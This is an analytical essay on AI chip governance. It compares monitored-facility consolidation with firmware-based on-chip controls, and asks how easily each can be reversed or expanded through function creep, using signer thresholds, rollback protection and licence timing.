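# Reversibility and function creep of AI chip controls, in monitored facilities and by remote update

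## Two ways to control AI chips, and what it means to reverse a control

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models. People who write about chip policy usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of AI chips, and only a few companies can manufacture them, which makes the chips attractive to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating them: large training runs are hard to hide because they use a lot of power, states can block chip sales, and a regulator can count the operations a chip performs.

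The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Some proposals would also regulate what owners do with the chips after buying them. One approach, consolidation, would bring the chips into a limited number of declared facilities that inspectors monitor. Another would leave the chips where they are and rely on on-chip controls, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report on, limit or stop its use. Comprehensive versions of both have only been proposed. Either would give somebody a power over computing that the same government or a later one could abuse, so it matters which is easier to undo and which is more likely to be used for purposes other than those it was adopted for.

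On-chip controls depend on firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware. A manufacturer can usually replace firmware by sending out an update, so a chip's behaviour may change years after its sale. To prevent unauthorised updates, the manufacturer approves each one by signing it with a secret number called a signing key, and the chip rejects updates without a valid signature. Any company, state or international body that holds such a key is a signer and has some control over which updates chips accept. The H100 already works this way. Ansari notes that Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture, and the chip checks its firmware's signature when it starts.

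### Gathering the chips

The fullest plan for consolidation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training and restricts some research, possibly for decades. To verify the cap, members would track down existing chips and bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities.

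Consolidation would change who may enter the largest data centres, but it might not require moving them. According to MIRI's commentary on a version of the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, provided that the national government and an international agency oversee them. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

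MIRI argues that because today's chips have weak security, consolidating them in monitored facilities is the only feasible option short of destroying the world's stock. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote checks would work on chips whose location nobody knows, since owners "could simply choose not to update" the firmware. They concede that centralised infrastructure, monitored training runs and tracked researchers could all serve an authoritarian government. But they argue that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency would reduce the danger. Here they are comparing a treaty with no treaty, which leaves open whether another way of enforcing the same cap would be less dangerous.

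### Leaving the chips in place

An early statement of the alternative is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The first use they proposed was enforcing US export controls by making smuggled chips useless, which is much narrower than enforcing a treaty. A security module on each data-centre chip would check for valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an operating licence. This licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it the chip would stop or slow down. Enforcing international agreements on large training runs could come later.

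*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, takes the idea much further. In its FlexHEG design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that can inspect all data and instructions passing in and out. The second processor's firmware can enforce a ruleset, a list of restrictions that later updates may change. The power to set the ruleset could lie with the chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or somebody in between.

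Petrie and colleagues accept that a global regime of this kind has "significant potential for abuse". Their remedies include requiring several major states to approve every rule, and leaving enforcement out so that the device only verifies claims. They say the second would give states no coercive power that they lack today. A companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a contrasting option in which an authority could restrict particular users' chips at its own discretion. The same enclosure could support all of these arrangements, so an owner who knows that a chip has one still knows very little about who can do what with it.

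Ansari's taxonomy grades each of 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Physical inspection of data centres is graded as deployable now, but this applies only to the visits themselves, which take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. No one has yet run a worldwide system of consolidated sites. Off-switches inside chips, remote disablement and FlexHEG all still need research and development, and a scheme in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run is speculative, with no prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into wide use.

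A regime could also start with monitored facilities and later move to controls in firmware, so anyone judging how reversible it is would have to judge both. MIRI's commentary favors consolidation for now, but says on-chip controls could replace it after two to five years of development, plus perhaps one or two years to retrofit chips that inspectors are already tracking.

### Function creep

Critics of chip controls often warn of function creep, the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purposes people accepted it for. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra argues that governments could come to monitor and shut down any computing they find inconvenient. Vipra compares the risk to facial recognition that police acquire to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. This is a prediction by analogy, since no government had such chip controls when Vipra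 wrote.

Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" and that none had analysed it. Koops, a legal scholar, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the proper activity of a system that processes data. The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system comes to do a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. It is contestable because people who noticed it would have grounds to object. People who call a change function creep are therefore partly asking for the debate that did not happen.

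This separates creep from an open extension of power. Suppose a parliament adopts on-chip controls to stop smuggling, and five years later debates using them against unlicensed AI training as well, hears the objections and votes yes. The decision may be bad, but it is not creep. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes much the same distinction, describing Koops's concept as expansion beyond a mandate "without an explicit decision".

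A legislature's approval does not rule out function creep. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces an example in Swedish surveillance law. In the 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of a handful of suspected foreign terrorists whom it could not deport, and legislators openly called this a departure from normal legal safeguards. A 2007 act widened such powers considerably, and the government defended it by citing the earlier law as precedent. In 2012, a further act let police agencies obtain communications metadata, including past locations, on their own authority. Parliament passed all three laws, but the later two came without any acknowledgement that the purpose had changed. A better test for chip controls is whether a change of purpose is openly acknowledged.

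Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays the same but the protections weaken. Sweden first barred its police and security service from directing the military's signals intelligence, then allowed it, and later removed a limit that had compensated for the change. The equivalent for chips would be reducing the number of governments whose signatures a rule requires from five to two.

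Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, raises a more radical objection to the concept of function creep. He argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, because their makers build them for repurposing, and that whoever dominates a system also decides what counts as its purpose. This argument is somewhat persuasive for on-chip controls, whose proponents advertise flexibility. The list of uses for these controls is already growing. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, wants chip-level checks so that states need not restrict AI models that anyone can download. But if every change of use counts as normal operation, the concept can no longer be used to distinguish hidden changes from debated ones. Koops's version keeps that distinction, and it applies to inspectors and their records as well as to chips.

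### Five questions about reversal

Reversing a control means repealing it, which requires deciding to end the restriction and then carrying out that decision. Whether either approach is reversible is too broad a question, so it helps to ask five narrower ones.

1. Who can reverse the control? It might be a legislature, a council of states, a company with a signing key, or the chip's owner. Where several parties must agree, each of them can also refuse.
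2. How long does it take? The clock has to cover the decision as well as the execution. Engineers might write an update in an afternoon after governments have argued about it for two years.
3. What does it cost? Moving hardware costs money and leaves chips idle. Repeal may also bring back the danger that the control was holding down.
4. Can outsiders check it? Neighbours can see lorries leave a data centre. Nobody can see a rule disappear from firmware without some means of inspecting the code and confirming which version a chip runs, which is one reason why Petrie and colleagues want their design to be fully open source.
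5. What latent capability remains? This is the power to restrict that stays in a system after the restriction itself is gone. A security module stays in the chip when its rules are lifted, and a register of chip owners stays in a ministry's files when the inspectors go home.

The fifth is easy to neglect because an unused power looks harmless, but a case Kornweitz describes suggests that the mere possibility of a new use can put people at risk. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, even though Palantir had no access to personal data. CNAS, by contrast, counts an unused power as an advantage, because once chips have the security features, governments need not use them immediately but can respond quickly when a threat appears.

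The answers also depend on who is asked. Suppose a university has 200 FlexHEG chips with a ruleset that caps the size of any training run, and three governments must sign any new ruleset. This control is easy for the governments to reverse. If they agree to drop the cap, they sign a new ruleset, and the chips install it at the next update without any action by the university.

Now suppose the governments keep the cap and the university believes they are abusing it. The university has no signing key, so it cannot produce a ruleset that its chips will accept. It can refuse further updates, but then the chips stop working when the update interval runs out. Petrie and colleagues suggest an interval of about three months. The university can try to reinstall firmware from before the cap, but many devices block such rollbacks. If it opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may permanently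 disable the AI chip. The university can reverse the control only by winning in court or in politics.

Owners of the chips that Scher and colleagues had in mind can still decline an update. Designs like FlexHEG deliberately remove that option, which is reasonable because an owner who can refuse a new restriction can also refuse a security patch. Under consolidation, by contrast, the chips in a monitored facility could run anything, but inspectors would notice what they ran.

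### Slow buildings, fast firmware

A common view is that controls based on monitored buildings are slow to change, while firmware controls are fast. If so, consolidating chips in monitored facilities makes a control harder to abuse but also harder to repair, and firmware makes both easy. The view has some support. CNAS presents on-chip controls as a way past "slow and complex structures" such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and imagines new export rules arriving through "a simple software update". Petrie and colleagues expect their devices to adapt very rapidly. If Anyone Builds It estimates that locating large data centres would take days or weeks, but warns that moving the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities may need more capacity.

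But this view combines four claims: that a consolidated system is slow to widen, that it is slow to dismantle, that firmware rules are quick to tighten, and that they are quick to lift. The evidence above covers some of these much better than others. CNAS praises speed in responding to new threats, which means adding restrictions, and being able to add rules quickly doesn't guarantee that the signers will agree to remove one. MIRI's estimates cover only the work of setting up consolidation. Once inspectors are inside a building, a government may need only a new instruction to have them look for something else.

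## How a firmware update adds or removes a restriction

How quickly a firmware update can tighten or lift a restriction depends on the steps between a government's decision and a running chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the FlexHEG proposal, gives the fullest description of those steps. Nobody has built the proposed system, but much of it extends procedures that manufacturers already use.

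Suppose five governments each hold a signing key for a stock of FlexHEG chips, and the chips accept any update that three of the five have signed. The current ruleset caps a training run at 10²⁶ operations. Three of the governments want to lower the cap to 10²⁵.

### From draft to running rule

Engineers write new firmware containing the lower cap and run the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, so the hash identifies that exact version of the firmware. Each approving government then combines the hash with its secret signing key to produce a signature. The chips hold the matching public keys, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

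Petrie and Aarne give the chip's check as a short program. It takes the firmware file, a set of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and k, the number of authorised signers, out of n, who must approve. It then works as follows.

1. Compute the hash of the firmware file.
2. Start an empty list of valid signers.
3. Take the next signature. Skip it if the signer is missing from the table or is already on the list.
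4. Otherwise, use that signer's public key to test whether the signature matches the hash. If it does, add the signer to the list.
5. Accept the update as soon as the list has k names. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

In the example, an update needs valid signatures from three of the five signers in the table (k = 3, n = 5). A file signed twice by France, once by Japan and once by a company outside the table would fail because it has only two valid signers.

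The program doesn't check what an update does. An update needs three signatures whether it lowers the cap, raises it, removes it, changes k or replaces the names in the table. Petrie and Aarne suggest that thresholds could vary, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and fewer signatures for changing a number within an agreed range. Tightening a cap could then be easier than removing it, which is one reason the choice of signers and thresholds matters so much to a repeal.

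Approval by k of n parties is still only a design for AI chips. Current chips run a simpler check, with the manufacturer as the only signer. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this check for two recent Nvidia generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. A small security processor starts from memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the hash and signature of the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and that piece checks the one after it. Nvidia writes that it has authenticated firmware on its data-centre chips since the older Volta generation.

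The same documentation describes settings, called knobs, that software can change without a firmware update, including the configuration of the fast links between chips. An outsider trying to confirm a repeal might therefore have to check a chip's settings as well as its firmware version.

Once an update is signed, its delivery at present depends on the owner. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues*, a list of problems with its DGX B200 server, operators must download firmware manually from a support website. They also cannot update the AI chips alone, because the firmware for the whole tray of components comes as one bundle. If a bundle included a restriction, an owner who refused it would also miss any security fixes in that bundle.

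According to Nvidia's release notes, *Version 25.12.2*, updating the firmware on the tray of AI chips in a DGX H100 server takes about 12 minutes. A server that has missed several releases may first need an intermediate version, but installation would still be a tiny part of the time needed to repeal a restriction.

### Why an owner cannot go back

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so a chip that checked only signatures would accept the version with the 10²⁶ cap again. Manufacturers prevent this with rollback protection, a counter in the chip that can only go up.

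Nvidia's *Ratcheting* describes how the company's vehicle computers block firmware below a minimum version. Each firmware file carries a version number inside its signed part, so changing the number invalidates the signature. The chip stores the minimum in fuses, tiny links that it can burn but never restore. It will not start firmware with a number below the minimum. It runs firmware with an equal or higher number, and if the number is higher, it can also burn more fuses to raise the minimum. One of the fuse counters has 32 fuses, which allows 32 increases over the life of the device. The start-up software can also lock the fuses so that malicious code cannot raise the minimum so high that it shuts out legitimate firmware.

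Data-centre equipment also blocks some firmware rollbacks. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use Hopper systems for confidential computing that they cannot return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out downgrading below a certain version on a network card of the type Petrie and Aarne would like to repurpose for FlexHEG. On the DGX B200, one component rejects a rollback even though its firmware is identical in the old and new bundles. Nvidia calls this a design limitation, so a blocked rollback does not necessarily mean that anyone decided to restrict owners.

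The usual reason for rollback protection is security. New firmware often repairs flaws, and an attacker who could reinstall the old version would get the flaws back. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a study of security hardware in vehicles, treats the protection as critical in cars, which may stay in service for more than 10 to 15 years. But a chip cannot distinguish an attacker reinstalling old firmware to exploit a flaw from an owner reinstalling it to escape a newer restriction, because both present the same validly signed file. Intel tells buyers of its network cards that enforcing a minimum security revision will limit their ability to roll back.

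Once the counter has moved past the old version, no owner can restore the 10²⁶ cap. To restore it, the governments must issue a new release. They can give the old code a higher version number and sign it again or, if several security fixes have accumulated since, have engineers delete the new cap from the current code.

### Reporting, enforcement and the expiring licence

So far the owner has been installing each update willingly. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary installation is enough when chips only report on their use. Each report includes an attestation, a signed statement of which rules the chip was checking. If a company stays on an old version, whoever receives the report can see this and reject the report. The penalty comes from outside the chip, as with the rule Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI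 Cloud Providers* describes the rule as requiring AI cloud providers outside the US to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to prove where their chips are.

A cap on training cannot rely on owners choosing to install the update, because a company that ignored it would carry on training under the old limit. Petrie and Aarne therefore combine the operating licence with a minimum firmware version. The chip stops if it has run for too long without a new licence, or if its latest licence requires a higher firmware version than the one installed. The governments publish the update, write its version number into every licence from then on, and wait for the old licences to run out, so they never have to send a command to a particular chip.

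Some mechanisms for adding or removing restrictions already exist in other products. Nvidia's network cards reject firmware versions on a forbidden list, which also has a field for the minimum allowed version. Through Intel On Demand, Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites these licences as a commercial precedent. An expiring licence that forces the owner of an AI chip to update is still a proposal.

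Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a firmware update could add basic licensing to chips already sold, possibly within a year. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary signature checks, rollback protection and secure memory, but it was unclear how much of that memory was free to record used licences.

Owners would still have to install the first such update. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future export applications. The chip would then attest that its version counter had gone up, proving that the owner could not return to firmware that doesn't require licences. If Petrie is right about the hardware, many H100s already have much of the capability needed for a licensing regime, and the remaining obstacles are getting Nvidia to sign one update and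 owners to agree to it.

### How long a restriction or a repeal takes

In this example of the timing, each licence lasts 90 days, close to the three months in Petrie and Aarne's example. The issuer sends one licence at a time, and the 90 days begin when the chip loads it. On 1 March the governments publish the 10²⁵ cap and raise the minimum version in all new licences.

An owner who renewed on 28 February can keep the old cap until 29 May, but one whose licence expires on 2 March has to install the update that day or stop work. If renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips will have reached their deadline after 45 days, and after 90 days every chip will either have the new cap or have stopped working.

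Updates can take longer to take effect at air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks. Licences and updates can reach these sites on a disk, and Gomes notes that chips can verify a licence entirely offline. Suppose a courier leaves on 28 February with a 90-day licence that has the old minimum version, and arrives 14 days later, on 14 March. The chips can then run under the old cap until 12 June. If the issuer sends several licences at once to reduce the number of trips, each extra licence adds 90 days to the delay. The longest delay is the number of licences per delivery multiplied by the length of each, plus the delivery time.

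| Site | Longest delay of a new restriction | Wait for a signed repeal if the owner sends for it at once | Wait if the owner leaves it until the next regular renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, one licence at a time | 90 days | Less than a day | Up to 90 days |
| Air-gapped, 14-day delivery, one licence at a time | 104 days | 14 days | Up to 104 days |
| Air-gapped, 14-day delivery, four licences at a time | 374 days | 14 days | Up to 374 days |

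The last column assumes that the issuer makes the repeal compulsory by raising the minimum version again. Otherwise an inattentive owner might never install the update.

Once signed, a repeal can therefore reach owners who want it much sooner than a restriction reaches owners who don't. This is an advantage of firmware over any method that involves moving hardware. But the table measures time only from the signature, after governments have agreed and engineers have written and tested the release. Petrie estimated that building a licensing system in firmware would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Deleting a rule should be quicker, but the new release would also need testing, because a flaw in any signed version can still be exploited on chips whose counters allow that version.

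Delay also works against a repeal because the 10²⁵ cap stays in place if the five governments fall out and sign nothing. If they also stop issuing licences, all the chips in the connected sites stop within 90 days. Stopping chips by default suits a regime worried about smuggling, but it leaves owners very vulnerable if the issuer misbehaves.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a partial remedy, a fallback firmware version that slows the chip down but that nobody can revoke. Choosing its speed is hard, because a fast fallback would let owners escape future rules and a very slow one would be almost worthless to them. Nobody could fix a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A restriction could also have an end date, since the design already includes an accurate clock. It would then lapse unless the signers renewed it, so disagreement among them would favour the owner.

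Shorter licences bring updates in faster but create more work for operators. For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way links that could carry licences in without letting any data out.

In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set number of clock cycles. The example given is 10¹⁵ cycles, which is just under a week of continuous use at 1.7 billion cycles a second. An idle chip uses no cycles, so the licence sets no calendar deadline for installing anything. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue more licences, they ask for proof that owners have used their earlier ones.

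### What an update can change

An update can only enforce rules about what the chip's hardware can measure and control, so the designs differ a good deal in how much function creep they allow.

A limit built permanently into a chip's circuits leaves the least room for later change. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict a chip's communication to under one gigabyte per second outside a pre-authorised group of chips, which would prevent owners from assembling large clusters. If the manufacturer fixed that limit in hardware, no later government could lift it or turn it into a different rule by update, and owners would have to buy new chips to be free of it. Ansari rates such chips as speculative. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question whether engineers could make such limits adjustable after manufacture, which would make them easier to repeal but also to tighten.

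*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that is only slightly more flexible. Manufacturers would scatter thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each controlling an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Every circuit stores an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function stops. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100's area.

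The manufacturer hardwires the public keys into the circuits, and in the basic design the circuits only permit or stop operation. The licence issuer can decide whether a chip runs and for how long, but cannot send it a rule about the size of training runs. Petrie mentions licences limited to particular models or approved workloads as future work, but these would presumably require chips with different circuits.

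This narrowness makes the off-switch hard to repeal. Nobody can remove the circuits from a finished chip, and even a generous licence is lost when the chip next powers down. Petrie envisages licences lasting days. A government that had abandoned the policy would still have to keep issuing licences for as long as anyone used the chips. It could instead publish its secret keys so that owners could license their own chips, but it could not reverse that decision. Licensing is also harder at isolated sites, because each request sends about ten kilobytes of data out of the chip, which Petrie acknowledges may raise concerns about leaks. A one-way link would not be enough, since requests must go out and licences must come in.

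The 2024 licensing design also begins by only permitting or stopping operation, but that limit is in its code. Petrie wanted the design to be easy to replace with finer controls and notes that one more firmware update could do this. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and the traffic on its links. Firmware that read those counters could plausibly enforce rules about how owners use their chips, even rules written after they bought the chips.

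A licensing scheme can also take on new purposes without any update. Petrie notes that the application form might ask for the owner's identity, location and intended use. An official could then begin refusing licences for a use that the government dislikes. This is close to the imperceptible change that Koops had in mind. A chip with simple hardware can't enforce complicated rules by itself, but that doesn't limit the reasons for which someone can refuse a licence.

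*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds a maximum, enforced on the chip, that no licence can exceed. This guards against an issuer who grants too much, but it doesn't protect an owner whose allowance falls to zero. That owner would need a guaranteed minimum, such as the fallback version.

FlexHEG leaves the most room for new restrictions, because its supervising processor runs general-purpose code. Petrie and Aarne discuss using the processor to count operations across a whole cluster, to detect reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to confirm that a developer ran safety evaluations properly, and to have a language model inspect records of the work. An update could add any of these functions years after the sale and could, in principle, also add rules about content. Updates would still be limited by the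 data the processor can access and by its computing power. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have enough power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, which is far more than an on-off switch needs.

In the original idea, which David Dalrymple developed, each ruleset would restrict later rulesets to prevent harmful updates, such as one that made devices start reporting to the authorities. Petrie and Aarne's wider group concluded that key aspects of this idea were probably infeasible, technically and politically, in early versions. Engineers could make a more modest commitment by making part of the code unchangeable, but each such commitment also removes a way to respond to new risks.

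A government that wants a power beyond what existing hardware allows has to wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Over the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, the government would need the manufacturers' cooperation, and its critics would have time to object. If the chips already had a programmable processor, the government would need only the code, the signatures and, for connected chips, one licence period.

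## Who must sign an update, and who can block a repeal

Once chips have a programmable processor, the main obstacle to adding a restriction is getting the update signed. Who must sign therefore largely determines how exposed owners are to further restrictions. *Resourced Authority* even says that whoever holds the trusted licence signing key "is the governance authority".

The simplest arrangement has one signer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would grant or refuse licences according to current risks, the user's legal status and compliance with safety rules. It could also cut off a chip that had become linked to a "disallowed actor". The authority could impose or lift a restriction with a single decision, which makes such a regime very easy to reverse and to abuse.

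FlexHEG's designers prefer to divide the power to sign updates among several parties. Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe ways to do this in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody has tried any of them on AI chips, but the United Nations Security Council has long used similar voting rules, and its experience shows how some of them work in practice.

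### Unanimity and supermajorities

Aarne and Petrie start from a configuration they consider simple and workable. A small group of major states or blocs, which they call approvers, must all sign any new ruleset. The ruleset expires after a period such as three months, but a majority of approvers can extend it. Smaller states could share one seat.

Requiring every approver to agree protects against abuse because any of them can veto a rule that only serves another's political goals. But it weakens safety, since the approver least worried about a risk decides whether the chips guard against it. Adding approvers makes this worse because a new one may be even less worried. Adding them also slows decisions about a technology that changes quickly.

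Aarne and Petrie make this point about adding rules. Once a rule is in place, the approver most worried about the risk can block its removal, and so can one that profits from the rule. Requiring unanimity makes an abusive rule hard to adopt, but if one is adopted, its supporters need only one approver on their side to keep it.

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members could block changes to its sanctions on Iraq, because Council decisions need nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. MERIP (1995), a publisher of research on the Middle East, called this power a "reverse veto". The resolutions were also vague about what Iraq had to do. Some members read them as covering Iraq's treatment of its own population, and human rights became part of the argument against lifting the sanctions, even though they remained a low international priority.

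A signer can refuse to repeal a chip restriction for any reason, including one unrelated to the restriction's original purpose. The restriction can then serve a new purpose without anyone amending it. If the signers agreed at adoption on precise conditions for ending the restriction, they would leave less room for this.

A rule that is hard to remove can also be hard to adopt. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, notes that the difficulty of undoing resolutions can make Council members wary of passing them. Governments might likewise refuse to sign a useful safety rule because they doubt they could ever repeal it.

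The main alternative is a supermajority, in which k of n votes are enough. States could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate for votes too. A supermajority can respond to a new risk even if one state objects, but it can also target that state, for example with a ruleset that throttles a type of chip or AI model used mainly there, perhaps to make a leading developer share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, which would in effect restore the veto. They add that some governments might accept being outvoted if they were more worried about one state becoming too powerful.

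### How likely abuse and deadlock are

If every change needs signatures from k of n signers, any k of them can impose a change, and any n − k + 1 can block one by refusing, because only k − 1 signers are left. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.) With five signers and a threshold of four, any two can block a change, including a repeal.

Call a signer captured if people who would abuse the chips control its key. Suppose that each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The figure is only for illustration. Captured signers can impose a rule if there are at least four of them:

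- exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- all five: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

Suppose that issuing or repealing a rule takes signatures from four of five signers, and that each signer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being captured. Captured signers can create a rule on their own only if there are at least four of them, which has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. They can block a repeal if there are at least two of them. The chance of no captures is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 0.410, so the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. Captured signers are therefore nearly 40 times as likely to be able to block a repeal as to be able to create a rule.

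| Signatures needed for any change | Chance that captured signers can impose a change | Chance that captured signers can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |

No threshold makes both figures small. A high threshold suits people who mostly fear new restrictions, and a simple majority suits those who fear being stuck with old ones. The right-hand column also understates how hard a repeal would be, because honest signers can refuse too, for example if they think the danger has not passed.

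Imposing a rule is less likely than blocking a repeal, but its effects can last longer. A block usually lasts only as long as the signers behind it keep refusing. Four captured signers, however, could use an update to remove the fifth from the list of authorised signers and add an ally. If one of the four governments were later voted out, the chips might no longer accept its successor's key.

If the 20 per cent chance applies again in each of five four-year terms, there is about a 3.3 per cent chance that at least four signers are captured together in at least one term, which is enough to take over the list permanently. The chance that captured signers can block a repeal in all five terms is only about 0.1 per cent.

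Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so the signers could guard against a takeover by requiring all five signatures to change the list of signers. But then no one could replace a signer that had lost its key or turned hostile.

Losing a signing key has the same effect as its holder permanently refusing to sign. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every key that can issue licences for embedded off-switches, the chips would be permanently disabled. Under a four-of-five rule for ruleset updates, losing two keys would permanently prevent any change to the ruleset. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each additional copy could also be stolen.

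### When captures are not independent

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that signers are captured independently. In the extreme case, where the same event captures all five signers or none, every figure becomes 20 per cent, whatever the threshold.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the signers are captured either all together or not at all, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that captured signers can impose a rule under the four-of-five threshold is then 0.25 × 20 per cent plus 0.75 × 0.67 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent, eight times the earlier figure. Correlation thus removes much of the protection that a high threshold is supposed to give, while the chance that captured signers can block a repeal barely falls, from 26 to 25 per cent.

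Signers could be correlated because they belong to one alliance, keep their keys in the same model of secure hardware, or react in the same way to a frightening incident. Choosing rivals would help with the problem of shared alliances. But rivals are more likely to refuse each other's proposals, so a council chosen to prevent collusion may have trouble agreeing on a repeal.

### Making repeal easier than restriction

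Requiring four of the five signatures for a new restriction but only two for a repeal would make rules less likely to last too long and more likely to end too soon. Captured signers could block a repeal only by controlling four of the five keys, which lowers that risk from 26 to 0.7 per cent. However, any two captured signers could lift a restriction that the world still needed, and the chance of that is 26 per cent.

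Low thresholds for releasing something valuable have failed in practice. *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge* (Kharif and Shukla, 2022) reported a theft from a service that moves cryptocurrency between networks. According to a security expert quoted in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*, any two of five keys could release the money, and the hacker had compromised two. Because the same attacker got both keys, this was also a case of correlated capture. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more resources than most thieves.

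The lower threshold for repeals is also difficult to engineer, because the signature check does not depend on what an update does. Two signers could label a file a repeal and hide new restrictions in it. The lower threshold would have to apply only to changes that a chip can recognise, such as raising a number within an agreed range or setting a particular rule to "off". Engineers would have to build in these settings when they wrote the restriction. Deleting arbitrary code would still need four signatures.

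Another option is to let a few signers start a repeal and give the others time to stop it. Galbraith calls the equivalent in Security Council resolutions a trigger termination, and says that its effect depends on who can activate it, what standard they must apply and how long it takes. For chips, two signers could announce that they believed a rule was being abused, and the rule would end after 30 days unless three signers voted to keep it. Captured signers would need three keys either to save a bad rule or to end a good one, and the chance of that is 5.8 per cent in both cases, the same as under a simple majority. Unlike under a simple majority, the rule would also end if the other signers were merely slow or absent. Galbraith thinks the Council uses such clauses too little, but would usually require more than one state to activate them.

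### Who benefits when a ruleset expires

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless its signers keep renewing it. Whether this protects chip owners from abuse depends on what the chip does when nobody renews the rule. It may lock down, fall back to a baseline of permitted uses, or run freely.

Lock-down is the safest default for people who fear unrestricted chips, but it gives anyone who can block renewal power over the whole industry. Suppose all five governments must sign every renewal. After an election, one of them decides the ruleset is abusive, but the other four will not repeal it. The new government can refuse to renew, but three months later every chip will stop, including those of the universities and companies it was trying to help.

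Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to renew the ruleset so that everybody else's chips lock down while its own keep running. Their basic configuration therefore lets a majority extend the current ruleset. With five signers, each with the same 20 per cent chance of capture, captured signers could force a shutdown 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if every signer had to renew.

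The extension lets owners keep working, but it helps them much less against a ruleset they object to. A rule that needed five signatures to adopt also needs five to repeal, but three are enough to keep it in force indefinitely.

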